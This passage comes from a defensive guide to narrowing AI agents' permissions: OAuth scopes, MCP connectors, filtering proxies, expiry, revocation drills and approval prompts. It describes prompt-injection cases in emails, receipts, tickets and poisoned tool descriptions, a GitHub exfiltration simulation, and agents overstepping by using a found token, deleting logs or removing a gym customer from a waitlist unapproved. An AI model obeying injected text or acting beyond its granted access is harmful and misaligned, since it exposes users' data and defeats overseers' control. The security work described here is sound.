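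MiniScope then asks the user to refuse any new scopes or approve them once, for the session, or always. It holds the real credentials and checks each call before passing it on. In one example from the paper, an agent is answering an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. But if instructions in an email lead the agent to send a reply to the wrong person, MiniScope lets the reply through, because the sending scope already covers it.

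The researchers tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications and also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%. This shows that models are unreliable at the calculation. Because MiniScope's own answer was the standard, the comparison doesn't show whether counting methods is the right measure of risk. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a request took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

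Zhu and colleagues compared the scopes that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the scopes their tools needed, and found that six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could call 50 methods when it needed 32, and its Google Calendar connector could call 12 when it needed 5. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting mail and events, although ChatGPT presented both connectors as read-only. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested only what they needed, but its Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. These figures date from late 2025, and the vendors may have changed the connectors since.

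### When there is no single smallest grant

Sometimes either of two grants is enough for a task, and neither would be enough with any scope removed, but each permits something the other does not. In that case, there is no smallest grant until someone decides which unneeded access is worse.

In Xu's example from Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft 365, an agent that manages the registrations of a company's applications can use either a single permission or a pair of permissions. The single permission reaches 243 operations, 153 of which change something. The pair reaches 297, but only 20 of them change something, so it can do much less damage even though it exposes slightly more.

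Xu measured how often a task has no single smallest grant by generating tasks from the permission tables that Google publishes for 517 APIs and from Microsoft's table for Graph. This was the case for 3.2% of the 2,822 Google tasks and about 30% of the Graph tasks in the two modes with enough tasks to judge. Reviewers will therefore seldom meet the problem with Google connectors but should expect it with Microsoft 365 connectors.

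When a task has more than one minimal grant, the choice between them can matter a great deal. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's service for app developers, one minimal grant gives access to 248 operations and another to 12,247. That is an extreme case. The median ratio between the widest and narrowest minimal grants was 2.0 on Google and 3.6 in Graph's main mode for users' work accounts.

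Xu built the tasks from the tables instead of observing real agents, so the rates for everyday work could be higher or lower. The tables also record which methods a scope permits but not whose data it covers, and including that detail can only add cases. For example, of the two calendar scopes, calendar.events permits fewer methods, but calendar.events.owned covers fewer calendars.

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For each one, a reviewer can note how many operations it permits, how many of those change data, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative powers. The reviewer can then discard any grant that is broader than another on at least one measure and narrower on none. The choice among the rest depends on which risk most concerns the company. The reviewer should probably accept more write access in return for less read access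 to a store of medical records, and more read access in return for less write access to a production system with little private data. A short note explaining the choice will help whoever reviews the connector next.

The vendor's own risk labels often don't show which permission is narrowest. Microsoft rates permissions from 1 to 4, but in the two main modes, 67–74% of the competing pairs had the same rating. Counts of the operations each permission allows seem more helpful. When Xu gave language models these counts, they chose the narrowest permission 79.9% of the time, up from 54.6% when they saw only names. Human reviewers would presumably benefit too, but nobody has run the same test on them.

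### A fixed grant or a grant for each task

These calculations require someone to list the methods in advance. This is possible for an assistant with one narrow job, but much harder for a general agent, which may discover halfway through a task that it needs another tool.

An agent usually gets a fixed set of permissions broad enough for everything it might do. This requires no further decisions and never interrupts the user, but the agent has permission to delete files even when it is only summarizing them. The alternative is to give the agent new permissions for each task and withdraw them when the task ends.

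In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four permission policies on 12 workflows they wrote for file storage, communication and cloud operations. They counted the unnecessary permissions the agent held at each step and added up the counts. Suppose a task has three steps that each need a different permission. If the agent gets all three permissions at the start, it holds two unnecessary ones at every step, for a total of six. If it gets each one when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

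| Policy | Average total of unnecessary permissions |
|---|---:|
| Every permission in the field, throughout | 117.33 |
| Every permission the task needs, throughout | 26 |
| Each permission from first use until the end | 13 |
| Each permission only during the step that needs it | 0 |

Limiting the grant to the task removed most of the excess, but under each of the first three policies the agent still kept an average of 13 units of access it had finished using. In a separate test with a small language model, the agent sent the message the user wanted and then received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another. The agent sent this second message in all nine runs under the first three policies and in none of the three runs under the last.

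The zero is a theoretical best, because the researchers gave the system the correct permission for each step. A real system has to predict which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested how well a small language model could do this for 600 written tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. With permissions weighted by risk, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

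Part of that reduction came from mistakes, since the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and be precise in what it grants. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

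An attacker may also influence the prediction. Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant extra access if someone slips a false requirement into the task description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about manipulated prompts. The coding-agent design in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reduces this risk by fixing the limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so hostile text in a bug report cannot widen it. But an honest bug report may also reveal a real need for more access, which someone then has to approve.

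An agent could instead request scopes one at a time as it needs them. Xu simulated this on 23,448 made-up Google workflows. A program that took the narrowest scope at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in about 99% of cases. Requesting access gradually therefore seems to rarely give the agent broader access than the workflow needs, at least on Google, but by the last step the agent still holds every scope it has collected.

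### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues designed their budget for borrowed permissions to solve this problem. An agent uses up its budget for as long as it holds access. In their elastic scheme, the agent's owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope, on what the agent can borrow. The organization also sets a ceiling, a list of permission combinations that no agent may ever hold. In their example, the ceiling includes Meta's Rule of Two, so a session cannot combine all three of untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send something.

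A separate program issues the credentials and charges the agent's budget for every minute it holds a borrowed permission:

cost per minute = s × the sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties in Meta's rule and 3 when it has two. The issuer always refuses a request that would give the session the third.

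Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, which count as untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds a second property. If the agent borrows both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it uses 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for six more and returns both permissions, it uses 93, including a small addition for the repeated request. The agent's planner receives these totals in advance and can choose the plan that uses fewer units.

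The paper also simulates an attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. The agent gets temporary read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. When it tries to open a public pull request, the issuer denies the request. The issuer denies it again after the agent has lost access to the private repositories, because the code may still be in the model's context.

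These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters were chosen to illustrate the idea. In the example, an attacker who controls the agent for a few minutes can still read eight private repositories. The attacker could also use up the budget so that the agent can't do legitimate work. Some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, exceed the ceiling and need an exception from the owner. The most important weakness is that the limits cover only credentials from the issuer, so they would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a token it found in a file.

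For an assistant that does the same job every day, a narrow fixed grant is probably best, since its methods are known and repeated approvals would add little. A coding agent whose work changes from hour to hour benefits more from a grant for each task. Companies can already do this in some places. Parkinson and colleagues note, for example, that a GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The elastic scheme may eventually work better than either, but companies cannot rely on it yet.

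### When no scope is narrow enough

Even a perfectly calculated set of permissions is limited to the scopes a service offers, and some services barely divide their access. Xu also examined 1,263 public API descriptions and found that their security settings mostly recorded how a caller logs in rather than what the caller may do afterwards.

Scopes also specify a kind of operation without its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limit for agents. For example, a scope can let a travel-booking agent make payments, but it usually can't restrict the agent to one payment of $400 to a particular hotel.

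OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to the OAuth standard, lets an application describe the access it wants in structured fields, such as the action, account, recipient and amount. The login service can show these details on the consent screen and attach them to the token. In principle, a mail service could use it to offer a permission such as "read unread messages from this week". But the standard supplies only the format, so each service has to define and enforce its own fields. Google's list of Gmail permissions contains only scopes. A customer can ask a vendor for this kind of permission but cannot create it alone.

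Without waiting for the service, a company can add a filtering proxy, a program that holds the broad token, receives the agent's calls and passes on only those that meet the company's rules. For the mail and calendar assistant, the proxy could add the "unread" filter to every request for a list of messages, record the identifiers Gmail returns and fetch only those messages. It could let the assistant insert events but not change or delete them, and refuse any event with guests from outside the company. These rules would remove most of the excess access that Google's scopes left, and would also stop a hijacked assistant from sending private mail to a stranger in an invitation.

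Agent software does not always make such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let developers control which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether each call, with its particular recipient or amount, was allowed. A proxy can also rewrite a call instead of refusing it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes one that works with MCP and removes private details the tool does not need.

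Someone has to write a proxy's rules and update them when the vendor changes its tools. The proxy should refuse any call its rules don't cover, so a harmless new feature may not work until someone allows it. The proxy also holds a powerful token, which makes it worth attacking. An agent that finds another copy of the token can bypass the proxy.

The protection a proxy provides also depends on who runs the connector. If the company runs it, the proxy can be the only program with the token. If the vendor runs it, the company can usually filter only the calls between its assistant and the vendor's server. The vendor still holds a token for the whole mailbox, and anyone who steals that token from the vendor can bypass the company's rules.

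## How to review an integration and keep its access narrow

Once a reviewer has worked out the narrowest grant, someone still has to own it, find out where the data goes, choose when the access ends and know how to cut it off in an emergency. The most detailed official advice on this for AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

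The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project publishes security guidance for developers and refers them to RFC 9700, the security guidance for OAuth. Customers can use *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) from the GenAI Security Project at OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* lists the guide's three principles as understanding a server's privileges, restricting and checking its behaviour, and monitoring it continuously. Much of the official advice is written as lists of recommendations, so a security team has to turn it into a procedure and fill some gaps.

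### Where the guides conflict or stay vague

A server can follow the MCP specification without checking who is calling it, because authorization is optional in MCP. But OWASP's separate guide for people who build servers requires OAuth 2.1, according to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch.

They also disagree about how long an agent should keep extra permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend revoking elevated rights as soon as a subtask ends. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization specification, however, when an agent needs a new scope, its application should request that scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions other operations need. As a result, an agent that had to delete one file in the morning may still be able to delete files in the afternoon. The agencies' rule is safer, and a company can approximate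 it by revoking the grant after an unusual job and reconnecting the agent with its normal scopes.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance is somewhat inconsistent about how much access to request at once. It allows a server to request scopes that the application may need soon. But it also lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts as a mistake, and the server's author decides which privileges are related.

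The agencies recommend short-lived credentials and regular audits but do not suggest how long credentials should last or how often audits should take place. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the sales manager's scheduling assistant, because it reads customers' mail. Many companies will use agents for such work anyway, and the agencies' more specific advice is more useful to them. The agencies also list the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, as further reading. Errico and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address agents' tool calls or the flow of data between connected systems.

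### List the grants and sort them by reach

The team first lists every grant, recording the integration, its purpose, its scopes or key, where the credential is stored, and a named owner. The agencies recommend a trusted registry of agents. The company should periodically compare it with the agents actually running and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. This comparison matters because a list compiled from memory will leave out forgotten credentials. API keys need a separate search of settings files and code, since they do not appear in a list of OAuth grants.

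The team then sorts the list by reach, and only afterwards by vendor. Reach usually varies more than the chance of misuse, as it did in the invented comparison of an established vendor with a start-up. Three groups are probably enough:

| Reach | Examples | What the team reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading one user's calendar, or a public repository | A few questions (the short review described below) |
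| Medium | One user's mailbox, or write access to one project | Scopes, tools and everyone who receives the data |
| High | All mailboxes, a production database, or any administrator account | The same, plus the vendor's own security and a test of revocation |

A credential that can create other credentials or change permissions belongs in the high group even if it can read very little, because whoever uses it can widen their own access. The agencies say agents should never be able to modify their own privileges. Within each group, the team starts with the vendors it knows least about. It still reviews a connector with access to every mailbox before one that can read a single calendar, whatever the vendors' reputations.

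### Compare the request with the job

The reviewer states the integration's purpose in one sentence, works out the fewest permissions it needs, and asks the vendor to explain any scope beyond those. The mistakes listed in the Model Context Protocol's guidance include scopes that cover everything and scopes whose meaning changes without a new version number.

If the vendor's explanation is unconvincing, the reviewer can deny the doubtful scope in a trial and see what stops working. Under the same guidance, servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes. A well-built connector should lose only one feature. If it fails to connect, the vendor may never have tested it with less access.

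Setting up an integration often requires more access than daily use. It may need a new database field or an address registered with a service, which only an administrator can add. A vendor may therefore ask for a permanent administrator account, but an administrator can usually make these changes by hand in a few minutes.

### Trace where the data goes

PromptArmor proposes checking each connector against Willison's three conditions for data theft. The reviewer should also check the assistant as a whole, because many assistants meet one or two of the conditions without any connector. Web search, for example, can bring in hostile text and send data out. Memory can bring private details from an old session into a new one.

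The reviewer also lists every company that will handle the data, including any second AI service behind the connector, and asks how the vendor keeps its customers' data separate. Errico and colleagues mention a bug that exposed data across customers in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management software company. No customer could have fixed that bug by changing its own scopes, though a customer whose connector had access to less data would presumably have had less exposed.

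### Give the agent its own identity

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own account and keys. The team can then see in the logs which agent did what, and can stop one agent without stopping the others.

A separate identity also creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, as one of the agencies' scenarios shows. A company gives an agent wide permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's would not.

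Errico and colleagues recommend per-user authentication, which ties access to the person who is asking. This suits an assistant that works for one person at a time, since it should not be able to open anything that person cannot. An agent that runs overnight with nobody present needs its own account. If several people can give that agent instructions, it should act only when its own permissions and those of the person asking both allow it, and the log should name both the agent and that person.

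### Separate reading from writing

The agencies suggest dividing an agent's work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader processes emails, tickets or web pages and passes a short result in a fixed format to the actuator, which has the write credential but never receives the original text. This is similar to the split between monitoring and repair that would have helped Composio.

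Companies that use a ready-made assistant can get part of this benefit from its settings, although these do not narrow the access that the vendor's token grants. PromptArmor reports that administrators can set each tool in Claude to always run, to need approval or to stay blocked, and can limit a connected app in ChatGPT to read-only access.

### Set expiry dates and log each call

An approval needs its own end date, because a connector with a refresh token can keep its access for years. The team has to revoke the grant on that date, manually or automatically, unless the owner has asked to keep it.

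The official guides leave each company to decide how long access should last. Reasonable starting points are an hour for administrator rights, 90 days for a new agent with access to customers' data, and a year for a read-only connector with limited reach. Access should expire on a working day, when someone will notice if a needed tool stops working.

For each call, the log should show the agent, the person who asked, the tool, the record affected and the result. MCP's guidance also recommends logging each request for more scopes and which scopes the service granted. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and a person to approve any request to delete them. They acknowledge that complete logs of an agent's reasoning become very large and repetitive. A short structured record of calls takes less storage and is easier to search. It should leave out tokens and message text,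 or the log will become another place where secrets are stored.

The team also needs the log from the service itself, because a gateway's log does not show calls that bypass the gateway.

### Review again when something changes

The team should review an integration again when its tools, scopes, owner or job change, or when a new company receives the data. The hashes and version pinning described earlier can be used to detect changed tools. According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT administrators can choose whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions or none for apps with custom settings. Enabling none is sensible for any app with high reach.

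OWASP's guide for server builders calls for cryptographically signed lists of tools. A signature lets a customer confirm that the vendor wrote a tool's description and that nobody altered it in transit. The customer still has to read the description, because a vendor can sign one that steers the model badly.

A company can also miss changes if it checks permissions only when an agent starts. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that handles support tickets uses a scheduling component from an outside company. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on earlier authorization decisions. The attacker can then use account-management functions and move on to agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend rechecking authorization at every request.

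### Practise revocation

Deleting an integration may leave its token working. Composio, which had to cancel many customers' connections after its breach in May 2026, warned that deleting a connection in its product does not guarantee that the service that issued the token will stop accepting it. Composio advised customers to use its separate revocation function, which sends that service a request to cancel the token, and to replace API keys at the service itself.

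Revocation can fail too. Composio said it could not revoke some connections (under 5%) from its side. Google, for example, refuses a revocation request if a Workspace administrator consented to the application for the company, or if someone has deleted or disabled the application's OAuth registration. The token then remains valid until an administrator acts, for instance by removing the application in Google's console.

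The 5% probably covers only OAuth connections, because Composio also said it could not revoke most API-key connections. The exceptions were a handful of services, including Vercel and Cloudflare. Even 1% of Composio's roughly 1.7 million active connections would be 17,000.

A team can find these cases before an emergency by practising revocation with a test account. Someone connects the integration, revokes its access at the service, and then makes a harmless request with the old token. If the request succeeds, the team should try again after an hour, since some services accept an access token until it expires. If the old token still works, the team has not found the right way to revoke it.

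The team should record who can revoke the access, where they do it, how long revocation took and what else stopped working. According to MCP's guidance, revoking one very broad token disrupts every workflow that depends on it. Separate narrow tokens make it easier to act on a suspicion, because a false alarm interrupts only one job.

### A worked review: an agent that sorts support tickets

Suppose a company that sells accounting software receives 400 support tickets a day. The head of support asks for an agent to categorize each new ticket, set its priority, and assign it to a team. The agent's vendor recommends connecting it with an administrator's API key for the help desk. The head of support offers to provide one, since it takes five minutes.

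| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent have to do? | Read new tickets and set three fields | It does not need to reply, delete, export or manage users |
| What would the administrator key permit? | Reading and deleting 600,000 old tickets, exporting customers' details and adding users | The request has high reach |
| Why does the vendor want an administrator key? | To create the category field during set-up | An administrator creates the field by hand |
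| Who can write text that the agent reads? | Any customer | Some tickets may contain hostile instructions |
| Who receives the ticket text? | The vendor and one AI provider | The contract has to cover both |
| How could data get out? | Through replies to customers and the agent's web search | The agent gets neither |
| How does the access end? | The help desk can cancel each token separately | The team tests this before launch |

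The team refuses the administrator key. The help desk offers narrower tokens, but the scope for changing tickets also allows replies to customers. An agent with that scope would read untrusted text, have access to private data and be able to send that data out.

The team therefore splits the job between the agent and a small program run by the company. The agent gets its own account and a token that can only read the queue of new tickets. For each ticket, it returns the ticket's number and three choices from fixed lists. The program holds a second token, which can change tickets. It checks that the ticket is in the queue and that the choices are on the lists, then sets the three fields. The program has no function for replying. The team also checks that the help desk does not email customers when these fields change.

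The head of support owns both tokens. They expire on Tuesday 9 February 2027 unless the head of support asks for a renewal and the log shows that the agent still uses the access.

Errico and colleagues describe a support ticket with instructions for an agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouses and upload them to an outside address. This agent would have no access to a warehouse and no way to upload anything. A hostile ticket could still make it mark an urgent complaint as unimportant, which support staff can correct once they notice. The vendor could also leak the new tickets it handles, some of which may contain passwords customers pasted in.

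The narrow design takes more work than using the administrator key, because an engineer might need two days to write and test the small program. If nobody has the time, the agent could suggest the three choices and let support staff accept them with a click. The agent would then need only the read token. In December, the head of support might want the agent to answer simple questions as well. That would require a new review, because the agent could send out what it reads in its replies.

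### What automated review catches

Software can do some of the checking. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for risky abilities in an MCP server before a company starts using it. Its static check searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest the server can run commands, change files or use the network. Its dynamic check runs the server in an isolated container, sends hostile inputs to its tools and records how the server behaves. The program combines its findings into a risk score.

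The researchers tested it on MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide hostile instructions in tool descriptions, and on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose.

| Test set | Static check | Dynamic check |
|---|---:|---:|
| 491 MCPTox samples | 367 flagged (74.7%) | Not reported |
| 2 vulnerable Python servers | 2 flagged | 2 flagged |
| 7 vulnerable JavaScript servers | 0 flagged | 7 flagged |

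The 74.7% figure overstates how protective the static check was. The check rated 92.3% of the MCPTox samples as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could have the program block new code automatically when the risk is critical, but that setting would have let all of these attacks through.

The static check missed all the JavaScript servers because it cannot yet analyse that language. The dynamic check flagged all nine servers, but it gave five of the seven JavaScript servers the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The dynamic check may have reacted to something these servers had in common rather than to their individual faults.

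The researchers did not test any harmless servers, so the results do not show how often the program raises false alarms. The rate could be high, since even a harmless file-storage server has to write files.

A scan of this kind also looks at what a server can do, but much of the danger depends on the token the customer gives it. A scan of the ticket agent's server might have reported that it uses the network, but could not have shown that an administrator key was far too broad for labelling tickets. A low score is poor evidence that a server is safe. The customer also needs a copy of the server to scan, which vendors of remote servers seldom provide. The program is most useful for software that a company installs itself, where each finding gives the reviewer a question to ask.

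### Which actions still need a person's approval

A company could have someone approve every action, but people may stop reading the prompts. Parkinson and colleagues argue that users are likely to approve broad increases in access so that they can get on with their work. In support, they cite a 93% approval rate from a coding-agent vendor's report on its own product.

The approval percentage alone doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 harmful requests. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 60 harmless ones, has the same 93% approval rate as a careless user who approves all 10 and refuses 70 harmless ones. The vendor would have to report how users responded to the harmful requests for readers to tell the two apart. Still, people probably read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.

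The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They suggest judging each kind of action by its impact, its likelihood and whether someone can reverse it. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

An incident from August 2026 shows why reversibility matters even in tasks that few people would consider high-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

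An interruption is therefore worthwhile when an action would do any of the following:

- delete something that has no separate copy
- send private data to a new recipient
- spend money
- change someone's permissions
- affect a person who has not agreed to it

An agent does not need an approval prompt to read a file within the approved scope or set a label that staff can easily change back. When a prompt is needed, it should describe the action's effect in words the user will understand. "Delete the production database and its backups" gives the user a real chance to refuse, unlike the bare identifier in PocketOS's deletion request.

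The agencies suggest having several agents, instead of a person, approve actions with moderate stakes. This saves time, but hostile text that misleads one agent may also mislead the others if they are built on the same model. The checking agents would probably be harder to mislead if they saw only the proposed action and the company's rules, without the email or ticket that led to it.

### The cost of narrow access

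Narrow permissions interrupt work. An agent fixing a fault at night may stop because it lacks one scope, and an employee may wait days for a connector that would have saved an hour's work. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that a server requesting missing scopes one at a time will force the user through several rounds of authorization for a single operation. The employees who lose this time seldom see the benefit, because a prevented breach leaves no trace.

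There is little direct evidence of how much time people lose this way. The simulations of MiniScope and of Noyan's permission predictor measured confirmation requests and wrongly withheld permissions, but not lost hours. Errico and colleagues cite organizations that reported saving 50–70% of the time spent on routine tasks after adopting MCP. That figure is second-hand and may come from the most enthusiastic users, but it gives some idea of how much time a delay could waste. If an agent would save an employee one hour a day, the employee loses 15 hours during a three-week review.

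Broad access has drawbacks even without a breach. According to MCP's guidance, users may decline a consent screen that lists too many scopes. Granados says the July 2026 version of MCP introduced no fundamentally new authorization concepts, so a team that already manages OAuth needs few new skills to keep access narrow.

A short review for low-reach requests would avoid most of the delay. A request could qualify if it covers only the user's own data, cannot send or delete anything, uses OAuth instead of a pasted key, and does not complete the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The reviewer would only need to confirm the scopes, the publisher, the owner and the end date. The start-up's single-calendar connector would pass in minutes if it is read-only. The sales manager's scheduling assistant would not qualify, because it reads strangers' mail and can invite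 outside guests to events.

Suppose a company receives 200 requests a year, and a full review takes six hours while a short one takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every request fully would take 1,200 hours. If 160 of the requests qualify for the short review, the total falls to about 293 hours, and most employees get an answer the same day. The saving depends on how many requests really have low reach, so the team should check a few short reviews each month to see whether people have begun to understate the reach of their requests.

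A company can also measure how much a narrow grant slows its own work, using the log of refused calls to count how often the grant stopped legitimate work and the dates on each request to see how long people waited. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an owner consider a wider permanent grant when an agent repeatedly needs the same extra permission for legitimate work. If the ticket agent's small program fails every week because the support team has added a new category, the team should change the program's list, because the wait doesn't make anyone safer.
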